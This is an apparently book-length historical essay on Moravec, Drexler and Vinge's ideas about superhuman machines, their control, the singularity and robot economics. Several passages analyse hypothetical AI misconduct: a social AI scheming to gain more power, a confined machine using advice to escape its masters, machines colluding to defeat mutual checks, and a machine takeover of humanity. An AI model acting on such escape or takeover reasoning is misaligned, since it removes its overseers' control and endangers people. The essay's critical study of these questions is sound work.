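The roboticist Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* with Harvard University Press in October 1988. Ten years before Good wrote that nobody could stop the machines from taking over, Moravec had come to the same view and recommended building them anyway. He listed the disasters that threatened humanity, which Good had never done, and argued that intelligent machines were the way to outlast them, though he was less concerned about whether any humans would survive.

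Moravec knew how little robots could do. In Platt's *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* profile, he recalled spending most of the 1970s trying to teach a robot to cross a room. By 1979 it got there three times out of four, but it took five hours to travel 90 feet. Other people's programs were already playing good chess. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, Leithauser (1989) quotes Moravec's explanation for the difference, which is that evolution has had a billion years to perfect seeing and moving, while reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought".

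Moravec blamed the gap on a lack of computing power and tried to measure the shortfall. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), an essay he first wrote in 1976, he estimated that human vision performs 10,000 simple operations a second, such as finding edges, on an image of a million points. The standard research computer needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He lowered this figure to 100,000 because a program could skip some of the work. With computer prices falling fast, he thought machines might match people within ten years. By 1988 he expected it to take about forty.

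### Culture outruns the genes

Moravec thought of intelligent machines as the next stage of evolution. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) describes a human being as the product of about a billion bits in DNA, which blind chance took some three billion years to select. Evolution then produced nervous systems that can learn, and learning is a faster kind of evolution. Culture passes on what individuals have learned. A good cheese recipe could cross Europe in a summer, while a gene that lets adults digest milk took thousands of years to spread there.

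People now depend on a great deal of information stored outside their genes, in their heads, libraries and computers. People still have to copy this culture and act on it, but machines do more of this every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called the resulting world "postbiological" and said that in it the human race has been "swept away by the tide of cultural change".

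Culture clearly changes faster than genes, but a culture without people might no longer be ours. Songs, laws and jokes have lasted because people liked them or found them useful, and machines would presumably keep the ones that suited machines.

### Why rush?

Moravec begins with an objection to his own view, on pages 100 and 101 of the book, which *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes. Intelligent machines "threaten our existence", he wrote, because even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in any competition. His essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) contains an earlier version of the passage and explains these advantages. Machines would cost less to make and run, so the same resources would support more of them. They would work tirelessly and could live in places that kill people. Putting men on the moon had cost forty billion dollars, while landing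 machines on Mars had cost one billion.

He added in the same essay that the machines would threaten us "however benevolent" they were, because they would live in our ecological niche. This is a problem for Good's docility condition, because even an obedient machine puts a man out of work if it does his job for a tenth of his wage.

"So why rush headlong into an era of intelligent machines?" Moravec asked. His answer was that we have very little choice "if our culture is to remain viable". The universe, he wrote, "is one random event after another". Sooner or later an unstoppable virus will evolve, a major asteroid will hit the earth, the sun will expand, invaders will come from the stars or a black hole will swallow the galaxy. (In the 1978 version the sun was going to explode as a nova, which a solitary star like the sun cannot do.)

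Moravec's solution was growth, because a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture is better at detecting and dealing with dangers, and disasters big enough to destroy it are rarer. A flood can wipe out a village but not a country, and an asteroid can wipe out everyone on a planet but not a culture that lives around many stars. He concluded that by growing rapidly enough, a culture has "a finite chance of surviving forever", where "finite" means greater than zero.

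### A finite chance of surviving forever

This would be impossible if the chance of destruction stayed the same every year, because destruction would eventually come. A culture with a 1 in 1,000 chance of destruction every year has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of lasting a thousand years. Its chance of lasting ten thousand years is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of lasting forever is zero.

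Now suppose the culture grows, and its yearly chance of destruction falls by 1 per cent each year. Its chance of lasting forever is then an endless product:

(1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.00099) × (1 − 0.0009801) × …

When the yearly chances of destruction are small, a product like this is very close to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of minus their sum. Here the sum over all future years is 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1, so the culture has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving forever. Nearly all the danger comes in the first few centuries, and after a thousand years the yearly chance of destruction is about 1 in 23 million.

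Moravec's words "rapidly enough" are essential, because a culture can get safer every year and still be certain to be destroyed eventually. Suppose its chance of destruction is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 1,001 in the second, 1 in 1,002 in the third, and so on. Its chance of surviving N years is then 999/1000 × 1000/1001 × 1001/1002 and so on, where each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving 999 ÷ (999 + N). That is one half after 999 years and about one in a thousand after a million years, and it approaches zero. A culture can last forever only if the sum of its yearly chances of destruction stays below some fixed limit.

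Moravec's culture could pass this test without growing at a fantastic rate. If it spreads through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. If its chance of destruction in each period falls in inverse proportion to that volume, the sum of those chances stays finite.

The weak point is the assumption that the chance of destruction keeps falling towards zero. This is reasonable for asteroids, which hit one world at a time, but much less so for dangers that a culture takes with it, such as a war between its settlements or a design fault copied into all its machines. The dangers Moravec listed all come from nature or from invaders. If a culture also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying itself, and growth does nothing to reduce it, its chance of lasting 100,000 years is only about 1 in 22,000. Building machines that threaten our existence might well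 add a danger of this kind.

The insurance argument doesn't justify rushing either. Suppose an asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity arrives once in a hundred million years on average. Waiting a thousand years before building intelligent machines would then add a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is worth accepting for a thousand years of work on making them safe. The sun will not be a problem for hundreds of millions of years. A virus could come much sooner, but better vaccines would address that threat more directly.

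In 1978, Moravec gave competition as his reason for developing technology quickly. He wrote that societies that automate will be richer and stronger than those that do not, and that if America alone stopped developing technology, it would soon succumb to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners. Cade had described a race between governments, and Moravec added an economic race. If the whole human race agreed to stop "by some evil and unlikely miracle", he predicted almost certain extinction in the long term. Competition may explain why people will hurry, and the disasters are a reason to spread beyond the earth eventually, but neither shows that people ought to hurry.

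It is not obvious that the insurance has to consist of machines. The physicist Gerard O'Neill was then proposing large settlements in space for people, and Moravec expected some of them to exist. But he argued in the 1976 essay that communities with more machines per person would expand faster, that the human part would become "a parasitic drag", and that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. This may be true, but the insurance calculation does not require anyone to expand fastest. People spread thinly over a hundred star systems would be safe from any asteroid, though perhaps not from faster-growing machines.

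### Who is rescued?

*AI Risk & Opportunity* summarises the passage as saying that people may need to rush towards artificial intelligence to reduce other threats to their existence. That would fit Good's machine, which protects people. Moravec's machines do not have to protect anyone, because he wanted to keep "our culture" viable. In the 1976 essay he wrote that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe".

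A person alive today might hope to go on living, or hope that there will always be human beings, or hope that somebody will always know who Shakespeare was. The argument from growth supports only the last of these hopes. (Bostrom's later definition of existential risk leaves some of the same uncertainty, since it refers to intelligent life and not to human beings.)

Moravec answered that we die anyway and that our only immortality lies in our children and our culture, so we should be glad to see that culture become as robust as possible. He added that the machines could store the information in human minds and genes and rebuild a human community if there were ever a reason to. In the 1976 essay he wrote that the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should" take along everything we consider important. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* he wrote that it "will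 certainly" do so, but he had added no argument. His own reasoning gives some cause for doubt, because if living people slow down a growing machine society, an archive of dead ones would too, though storing the dead would take far fewer resources than supporting the living.

Moravec later expected taxed robot companies to support people in comfort for a while. But he told Platt that humanity would not last long once machines that had evolved in space wanted the earth, and that the takeover would be "swift and painless". He said the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them.

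Moravec's appealing comparison with children leaves out why parents accept being replaced. Parents will die whether or not they have children, but humanity has no fixed lifespan, and his mind children would hasten its end. Most parents would feel differently about children who would shorten their lives. According to Platt, Weizenbaum complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. That comparison is extreme, since Moravec wished nobody harm, but it is understandable that a cheerful account of the end of the human race upset Weizenbaum.

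### Moving into the machine

In his 1976 essay, Moravec offered "the egomaniacs among us" a way to go along with the machines. They could move their minds out of their brains and into computers, an idea people now call mind uploading. He had been thinking about it since high school, when a student denied that a machine could ever be human and Moravec suggested replacing the neurons of a brain one at a time.

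In the essay, the patient lies awake on an operating table while a surgeon, probably a robot, examines a clump of about 100 neurons. The surgeon writes a program that imitates the clump and feeds it the same signals. The patient gets a button that switches between the clump and the program, and presses it as often as he likes. Once he is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump. In the book, the surgeon continues until the skull is empty and the old body dies, and the patient finds himself in a new one. Moravec also described a gentler method, in which a computer monitors the signals between the two halves of the brain for years and gradually takes over as the brain ages.

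The patient could then think a thousand times faster, keep spare copies of himself in case of accidents, and travel to the moon by radio.

Whether he has survived depends on what a person is. The critical essay *Pattern Identity* summarises the view Moravec relied on, that a person is a pattern and a process, and that the material supporting them does not matter. Moravec contrasted this with "body-identity", the view that a person is the particular stuff he is made of. Many philosophers would accept something close to the pattern view. Eric Olson, who writes on personal identity, calls it a widely held assumption that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, which means that his later mental states resemble and result from his earlier ones. A good argument for the pattern view is that the body replaces much of its material over a lifetime, and nobody thinks that a man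 of fifty died at some point because most of the atoms he had at ten are gone.

Copying causes more difficulty. Suppose the surgeon scans the whole brain without damaging it, starts the program in the computer, and then asks the patient for permission to kill him. On Moravec's view the patient would lose only his memories since the scan, because his pattern is safe. Most people would refuse. Moravec thought this reaction was a misconception that comes from being used to having one body each. He may be right, but the patient and his copy can now talk to each other, which makes it hard to believe that they are the same person. The gradual operation avoids this problem because the two never exist separately, but it isn't clear why doing the job slowly should make the result the original person rather than a copy.

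Moravec did not expect uploading to preserve a person for long. He thought uploaded minds would have an overwhelming incentive to exchange memories and skills, since other people's talents would often be better than their own. "In the long run you will remember mostly other people's experiences", he wrote in 1978, and he expected communal minds to replace separate selves. Leithauser suggested that humans might make themselves extinct on the day they became immortal, because individuals would live forever but the species would vanish, whereas Moravec expected the individual to vanish eventually as well.

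### Penrose's objection

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1990) made the main contemporary attack in *Matter Over Mind*, a review for The New York Review of Books. He called the scene with the robot surgeon one of the book's "more horrific passages". He suggested that a patient might not notice the loss of one small part of his brain, and that as the surgeon removed more, there would be less of the patient left to notice anything. The patient's awareness might fade away, whatever the computer did afterwards.

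The button would not help detect this. If the program sends the same signals as the neurons did, the patient will say that he feels no difference, whether or not he has lost something. That is a good objection to the test, but it does not show that awareness would fade. If awareness did fade, then halfway through the operation the patient would sincerely report a vivid red sunset while hardly seeing it, even though the rest of his brain was working exactly as before. This is possible, but it would be a very odd mistake.

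Penrose's broader complaint was that Moravec treated a disputed assumption as settled. Supporters of what Penrose called strong AI hold that any sufficiently elaborate computation produces consciousness, whatever does the computing. The philosopher John Searle held that a computer could in principle simulate a brain, and control a robot that behaved just like a person, without being aware of anything. Penrose had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that the brain does something no computation can reproduce.

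The outcome of Moravec's rescue depends on which view of machine minds is correct. If strong AI is correct, the heirs are conscious, and Penrose conceded that people would then eventually have to face something like Moravec's picture, though perhaps not within forty years. If Searle is correct, the machines could still take over, but the growing culture would be Good's zombie world on a very large scale. If Penrose is correct, computers will never truly understand anything and people will stay in charge, but no machine could carry on the culture without them.

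Penrose also doubted the forecasts. He thought too little was known about the brain to extrapolate from the retina to the rest of it. Moravec had compared the control systems of current robots to spiders, and Penrose said he would like to see a robot of that size spin a web. His main complaint was that the book did not separate established fact from "wild speculation". One example was Moravec's idea that future computers might bring back the dead by calculating the past from the present, which Penrose called a total misconception because nobody could ever know the present state of the world accurately enough. The complaint is fair, and it also applies to the idea that machines could rescue humanity, because Moravec described uploading and the inheritance of the universe with much the same confidence as his work on robots.

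Moravec replied in *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* (1992) and returned to the subject several times. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he allowed that "there is room for brilliant people to disagree". He thought the dispute depended on whether the brain works entirely by physical law and whether a computer can simulate physical law. He saw no good scientific evidence against either, and compelling indications that both were true. This is a reasonable answer to Penrose, who had claimed in the review only that the laws of nature could be ones that no computer can follow.

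It does not answer Searle, who already accepted that a computer could simulate the brain. In Searle's best-known argument, a man in a room holds an intelligent conversation in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols, without understanding a word. Moravec pointed out in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL"* (1999), sent to *The New York Times*, that each second of such a conversation might take the man 50,000 years and billions of scratch notes. That is a good reason to distrust intuitions about the room, but doing the same steps faster would not obviously add understanding.

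According to Platt, Moravec sidestepped the question of consciousness by saying that a robot could act conscious and claim to be conscious, and asking how anyone could prove it was not. But nobody could prove it was conscious either, and people would want to know before leaving the universe to robots.

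## Drexler and Vinge on using and surviving superhuman machines, 1986–1993

Moravec wanted insurance against asteroids and the expansion of the sun. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), two years before *Mind Children*, Drexler described a danger he expected people to create themselves, and proposed that machines far faster than any human engineer should design the defence against it. Unlike Good, he explained what the machines would save people from, and how.

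### An engineer for the defence

The danger comes from molecular nanotechnology, which means building things molecule by molecule. Living cells already do this when their ribosomes build proteins by following instructions in RNA. Drexler expected engineers to make more versatile machines, which he called assemblers, that could put atoms together in almost any reasonable arrangement. Assemblers could also build more assemblers. If each one copied itself once an hour, one would become nearly 17 million in a day, so assemblers could make houses and rocket engines very cheap.

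A self-copying machine designed badly, or as a weapon, could destroy much of the life on earth. The technical survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes Drexler's example of artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than a solar cell. Even these could crowd out real plants and cover the planet with inedible foliage.

Drexler thought this danger would be unusually hard to prepare for. A dangerous replicator (his word for anything that copies itself) is much simpler to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. The defence would have to consist of molecular machines, so nobody could build it until dangerous replicators were already possible. He concluded that there would be a time of danger whatever people did beforehand.

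Drexler suggested several ways of getting through it. The "leading force", his name for whoever built the first assemblers, could give everyone else versions that make only houses or computers and cannot copy themselves freely. Engineers who needed more freedom could use a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb, with a work space no wider than a hair. Any attempt to break in would set off a charge that burned everything inside. The leading force could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler called these delaying tactics, because somebody would eventually develop assemblers independently, and only totalitarian policing could prevent it.

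As a lasting remedy, Drexler proposed an "active shield", an automated defence that would fight dangerous replicators as white blood cells fight germs. Engineers would develop it through an arms race inside sealed laboratories, with some inventing threats and others inventing defences. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had already evolved successful fleets for a naval war game. Drexler supposed that automated engineering systems might work a million times faster than human engineers. If the leading force ran them for a year, it could build a shield based on a million years of engineering.

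This is a better job for a superhuman machine than any Good had found for it. Nuclear war was mainly a problem of trust between governments, which a brilliant engineer can't supply. A shield against replicators is an engineering problem, so a better engineer is the right thing to ask for. Drexler also gave a reason why the machine had to arrive by a particular time, namely when assemblers did, whereas Good had only said "early". (Bostrom later made the order in which technologies arrive into an argument of its own.)

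But the same speed would help an attacker. Suppose a human team would need 1,000 years to design a replicator that kills everything, and 500,000 years to design a shield that stops it. At a million times the speed, the replicator would take about nine hours and the shield six months. A hostile country that got its own system early in those six months could strike before the shield was ready. Faster engineering shortens the dangerous period, but the defender still needs a long lead.

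Drexler wrote that with fast replicators or advanced AI, being a single day behind could be fatal. He wanted the democracies to have a large enough lead to be cautious, since people who think they are losing a race may panic. His plan therefore needs the right side to win Cade's race easily. For simplicity, he described that side's government as "the good guys, attempting to be wise", and he admitted that the Soviet Union might attack while it still could. To reassure the Soviet leaders, he suggested open institutions and an invitation to take part in the work, though this probably would not have satisfied a Soviet general.

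Chemists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, later disputed the science behind assemblers. If they are right, assemblers pose no danger, and no superhuman machine is needed to protect against them.

### Using a machine without trusting it

The shield would be useless if the machine that designed it were against us. Drexler distinguished technical AI, which designs things, from social AI, which can converse as a person does. He thought social AI presented obvious dangers, because passing for a human being requires making plans and pursuing goals, so such a system could also "plot and scheme", for example by persuading its owners to tell it more and make it more powerful. A system that designs shields need not resemble a person. It might be more like a market, in which many simple programs propose or analyse changes and pay one another for the service.

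The distinction gets weaker as the machine gets more useful. Drexler conceded in his notes that people who want the most from technical AI will have to make it understand human speech and desires. Wiener had warned that an engineer who doesn't know what people want builds the wrong thing.

Drexler also proposed that machines should "check and balance one another", as institutions do in a democracy. He thought that a system with many independent parts, including some that reject ideas on ethical grounds, could be trustworthy "at least by human standards". This protects people only if the machines don't join forces, and Good had expected the American and Russian machines to do that. Machines built by the same methods may also share a fault and so fail to notice it in one another.

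The rest of Drexler's plan, as Vinge summarises it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), was to constrain superhuman devices with rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". Good's condition that the machine be docile depends on its willingness to help people control it. Drexler was trying to do without that willingness, since people can test a machine's designs whatever its attitude towards them.

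Drexler designed sealed laboratories to let out information but no replicators. This is enough to contain a deadly replicator, since a picture of one on a screen does no harm, but a clever machine would use information to get its way. Drexler himself had remarked that intelligent people have done great harm through words alone. Testing helps with bridges, which have to bear known loads, but a shield has to stop attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so its testers would have to rely heavily on the machine that designed it.

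### The singularity

Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, presented his paper in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored partly by NASA. He had already used the idea in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which he describes on his web page, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. The function 1/x, for example, grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and has no value at zero. Von Neumann had applied the word to history before Vinge did. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge,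 the singularity was essentially the creation of minds greater than human ones, the point at which people would have to discard their models of the world.

Vinge argued for such a sharp break by comparing people with animals. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests changes on living bodies. People can test ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left animals. Good's intelligence explosion would then follow, and Vinge thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within a century.

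He listed four ways of getting there:

- engineers build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind;
- people become so closely joined to computers that it is reasonable to call them superhuman;
- biologists improve the natural human brain.

Having several routes made Vinge more confident, since a failure on one need not stop the others. But the first three depend largely on better hardware, so they could all fail together. Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts had been promising thinking machines for thirty years. To avoid a date that kept moving, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. (The window is still open in 2026.)

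The dates match what specialists then believed about hardware. At a workshop held by the Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would equal the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people thought, and that the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about 15 years and closing the larger about 50.

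So even the pessimists' figure only postpones the event, unless progress in hardware stops. Vinge considered what would happen if people could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips. Progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have some extremely powerful computers, but none would ever become self-aware. People might remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress. He also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would come only after hardware was much more powerful than the brain.

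### Why nobody can stop it

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic, military or artistic advantages that a country which forbids them merely ensures that "someone else will get them first".

Drexler had already worked through the alternatives in more detail. One country could ban the research, but then a more repressive one might take the lead. A worldwide ban would be hard to define and hard to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, so negotiators can specify what they are banning, whereas ordinary computing leads to advanced AI in small, useful steps with no natural place to stop. Inspectors can find a reactor, but they can't be sure that nobody has a dangerous program in a basement. One power could enforce a ban by conquering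 the others, but it would have to fight countries with nuclear weapons, and it might not restrain itself afterwards.

The history of biological weapons supports the point about inspection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them but secretly built an enormous programme to make them. Most countries gave them up, however, so an imperfect ban may still reduce how many people work on something and slow it down. That would not be enough for Vinge, who thought only one project had to succeed, but it might satisfy Drexler, who opposed stopping research but wanted activists to delay particular dangers until people were ready for them.

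Vinge thought people could influence the outcome. He wrote that small things start the largest avalanches and that people are free to set the initial conditions, though it might not be clear which push is the right one.

### From rescue to survival

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*. Good had argued that people must build a superintelligent machine in order to survive, whereas Vinge assumed that they would build one anyway and asked how they could survive it. He thought the machine itself might be the approaching disaster, so it did not have to arrive in time to prevent another one.

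Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its "most disturbing consequences", above all that such a machine would be nobody's tool. This is a fair criticism of Good's 1965 paper, the only one Vinge quotes, but less so of Good's work as a whole, since he had written about human extermination in 1959 and about the uselessness of the power switch in 1970. Vinge also compared the machine's relation to us with ours to rabbits, but rabbits did not design us, whereas the makers of a machine have some influence over its goals.

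Vinge argued that confinement would fail by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years of the prisoner's time, he thought, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set him free. At that ratio, if the masters spend a minute reading a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one.

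The example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, as a human prisoner would. A program that only designs shields may have no such goal. The masters could also refuse to act on advice they don't fully understand, but they would lose most of the benefit, because they built the machine to tell them things they could not have worked out. Following more of its advice gives it more influence over what happens outside the house.

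Vinge raised a different objection to building rules into the machine, as Asimov had imagined. He believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competitors would prefer the dangerous kind. The disadvantage grows with the machine's speed. If a person must approve each important step and takes an hour to do so, a machine that thinks a million times faster than its supervisor waits the equivalent of 114 years each time.

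Drexler and Vinge's disagreement about control is largely about whether one force can stay far ahead of its competitors. If it can do so for long enough, Drexler has an answer to Vinge, because the leading force can accept delays, keep its machines slow and check their work. Vinge's argument is much stronger if several companies or countries are close together, and a long lead seems hard to keep when advances are worth so much to whoever makes them.

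Vinge still found the hope attractive. He described a dream of a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, who could grant every safe wish "(whatever that means)" and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. People would live in a universe they never really understood, full of "benevolent gods", though one of his own wishes might be to become one. This is the nearest he came to claiming that superintelligent machines could save humanity.

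Vinge described the bad outcomes at more length. The human race might die out physically, and he cited Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. *Engines of Creation* contains a similar fear about totalitarian states that need neither workers nor soldiers, and Mumford had worried about rulers who no longer depended on people who could disobey. Vinge thought extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. Superhuman minds might still use minds of about human ability as components of larger systems. Some of these minds might be very like ours, but with a single-minded devotion to their task that people in 1993 would have treated as madness.

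### Good's rule for superiors

Against this, Vinge offered a rule that he attributed to Good, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find where Good had published it, and his list of sources includes a request for help.

People who follow the ordinary Golden Rule tend to benefit, because a neighbour whom you help may later help you. A hen cannot return a person's favour, and people would presumably be just as unable to return a superhuman machine's. Vinge admitted that it was hard to explain what anyone would gain by following the Meta-Golden Rule, and that most of his friends did not believe in it. One possible reason to follow it is that a machine may suspect that somebody will eventually build a cleverer machine, which will judge it by how it treated people.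 That reason holds only if the cleverer machine cares how people fared, and why it would care also needs explaining.

Vinge suggested that if people could follow the rule themselves, this would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is. The evidence would be weak, since a machine might have quite different motives from an animal that evolved to raise children. The human record is not encouraging either, because many people who would spend a month's wages on a sick dog eat eggs from hens that have never been outdoors.

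### Joining people to computers

Vinge thought that if people can choose only the initial conditions, they should look beyond artificial intelligence to what he called intelligence amplification, which means reaching superhuman ability by joining people with computers. Ashby had used the phrase for a separate machine that searched for ways to reach a goal people had chosen, whereas Vinge wanted the person to be part of the machine.

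Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, and anyone starting from nothing would first have to understand what a mind is. He thought this amplification was already happening, mostly unnoticed. Someone with a doctorate and a good computer, he wrote, could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, making computers portable, and running experiments that would give the developing brains of animal embryos access to simulated neural structures. A direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who could otherwise communicate only by choosing from menus. He thought the Internet was developing fastest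 and might bring about the singularity before anything else did.

Amplification removes the need to write down everything humans want, because an amplified person starts out with human wants. The paw in "The Monkey's Paw" grants wishes literally, so its user would have to spell out every want.

The neighbours of an amplified man, however, would live beside somebody with superhuman powers and depend on his goodwill. This is the control problem with a person in place of the machine. People have usually been able to limit a tyrant because he needs soldiers who may refuse his orders, and because he is not much cleverer than everybody else. Amplification could remove both protections. One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that it might create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge agreed that evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind engineers built from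 scratch might even be more benign than one that started from "fang and talon".

If everyone received the same powers at the same time, nobody would be at anyone else's mercy. But by Vinge's own reasoning about competition, an army or company that amplified its people first would be unlikely to wait for the rest of the world to catch up.

The computer might also come to dominate the partnership. When a person and a chess program play as a team, the person makes the decisions as long as the program is the weaker partner. Once the program is so strong that the person's changes usually make its moves worse, the team does best if the person does nothing. This hardly matters in chess, where the aim is fixed, but it would matter a great deal in politics, because the program's aims would in practice become the team's. Its makers would then have to get those aims right, which is the problem that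 amplification was supposed to avoid.

Vinge had hoped that his discussion of amplification would lead to "some clearly safer approaches". By the end, he was sure only that people should consider the proposals and that these might give them more options.

### The best that people could ask for

Vinge ended by supposing that people could have everything they hoped for. They would become their own successors, and their knowledge of where they came from would temper any injustice. Anyone who preferred to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". People could live as long as the universe lasted.

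Vinge found this best case disturbing too. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would be more like a repeating tape than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have little in common with the mind it started as. Superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and could copy parts of themselves and merge them. Moravec had expected something similar and was cheerful about it. Vinge wrote that from one angle this fitted many of our happiest dreams, but from another it was a lot like the worst case he had described.

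Vinge thought the new era would be "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate minds that do not change. He still expected some kind of ethics to apply, perhaps including the Meta-Golden Rule. He doubted that people could recognise the good outcome as good, but he did not say it was impossible.

Some of Vinge's own examples suggest that he gave up on the old frame of good and evil too quickly. He called it bad for the human race to die out, or for minds like ours to spend their existence as components. Minds that merge can presumably still suffer, and a person deciding today whether to hurry towards the singularity can only use today's idea of good and evil. The harder question is how much anyone can know beforehand about minds so different from ours. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued over whether people could understand such beings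 at all, in an email discussion that Vinge joined. If people can't understand them, Vinge's best case is as much a guess as his worst.

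## Robot industries that would support a retired humanity, 1976–1999

While Vinge doubted that anyone could picture life beside superhuman machines, Moravec described in the 1990s how robots would take over all paid work, governments would tax the companies that used them, and people would live on pensions funded by those taxes. No earlier writer who hoped that machines would look after humanity had explained in such detail how this would work. Good had expected intelligent machines to cause unemployment, and Clarke had looked forward to "full unemployment" but did not work out the economics.

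### Shares for everybody

James Albus, a robotics engineer at the National Bureau of Standards, the American government's measurement laboratory, had already tried to work out the economics. *Peoples' Capitalism: The Economics of the Robot Revolution* (Albus, 1976) started from the fact that a machine that replaces a worker still produces income, which goes to the machine's owner. As Moravec later described it, Albus proposed giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned the automated industries. Most people would live on the income, and those who squandered their shares could work for others.

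Most people cannot afford enough shares to live on, so somebody has to lend them the money. In a later version of the plan, the government issues everyone credit to start a personal investment fund. If it lends a woman $100,000 at 3 per cent and her fund earns 7 per cent, she has $4,000 a year left after paying the interest, without having saved anything. This works only while shares earn more than the loan costs. If the government lent the same sum to everybody at once, the rush of buyers would raise share prices and lower returns.

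The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had worked on the wheeled robot that *Life* described in 1970. Many of his colleagues believed that machines would surpass human mental abilities within fifty years at most. Nilsson (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, argued that people should greet the end of their jobs enthusiastically, since most would rather spend their time on something else. He thought it a paradox that people feared losing their jobs, and looked for one economic and one psychological reason.

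The economic reason is that a man whose job disappears loses his income, and his country's greater wealth is little comfort to him. People don't resent dishwashers, because the person a dishwasher saves from work usually owns it. Albus wanted people to own the factories in the same way.

### Four generations of robots

Moravec's scheme depends on what he called the universal robot, a single machine that can do many jobs by running different programs. In conversation with Platt, he compared it to a Nintendo games console. With one cartridge it would change the oil in your car, and with another it would patrol your property. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) divides the robot's development into four stages of about ten years each. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) gives the computing power for each stage in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and *Rise of the Robots* revises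 those amounts upwards.

| Generation | Dates (1993) | MIPS needed (1993) | MIPS needed (1999) | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 | Finds its way about and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3 million | 100 million | Reasons about what it simulates |

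His example in 1991 was a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. If a first-generation robot hits its elbow on a cabinet while chopping the beef, it will keep doing so until somebody moves the chopping board or rewrites the program. The second generation's program has weighted alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left. When the robot hits something, a "pain" program lowers the weights of whatever it has just done, and a "pleasure" program raises them when a job goes well. After enough collisions, the robot switches hands. The third generation makes these mistakes in a simulation of the kitchen, so it cooks the real dinner correctly the first time.

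The fourth generation can also reason about its simulation. If told that water is running in the bath, it works out that the bath will overflow and goes to turn off the tap. People can give it a purpose instead of a program, such as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". Moravec expected the reasoning programs to find a solution of whatever "subtlety and deviousness" the task required. An instruction to earn a living leaves out at least as much as the father's wish for £200 in "The Monkey's Paw", and Wiener would not have trusted a devious machine to carry it out.

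People also gradually drop out of the process. In the first generation, supercomputers at the factory do the learning under human supervision. In the second, the robot learns for itself, and the factory's computers run simulations to choose its conditioning programs. The third-generation robot runs its own simulations while the factory's machines plan, and the fourth-generation robot does its own planning.

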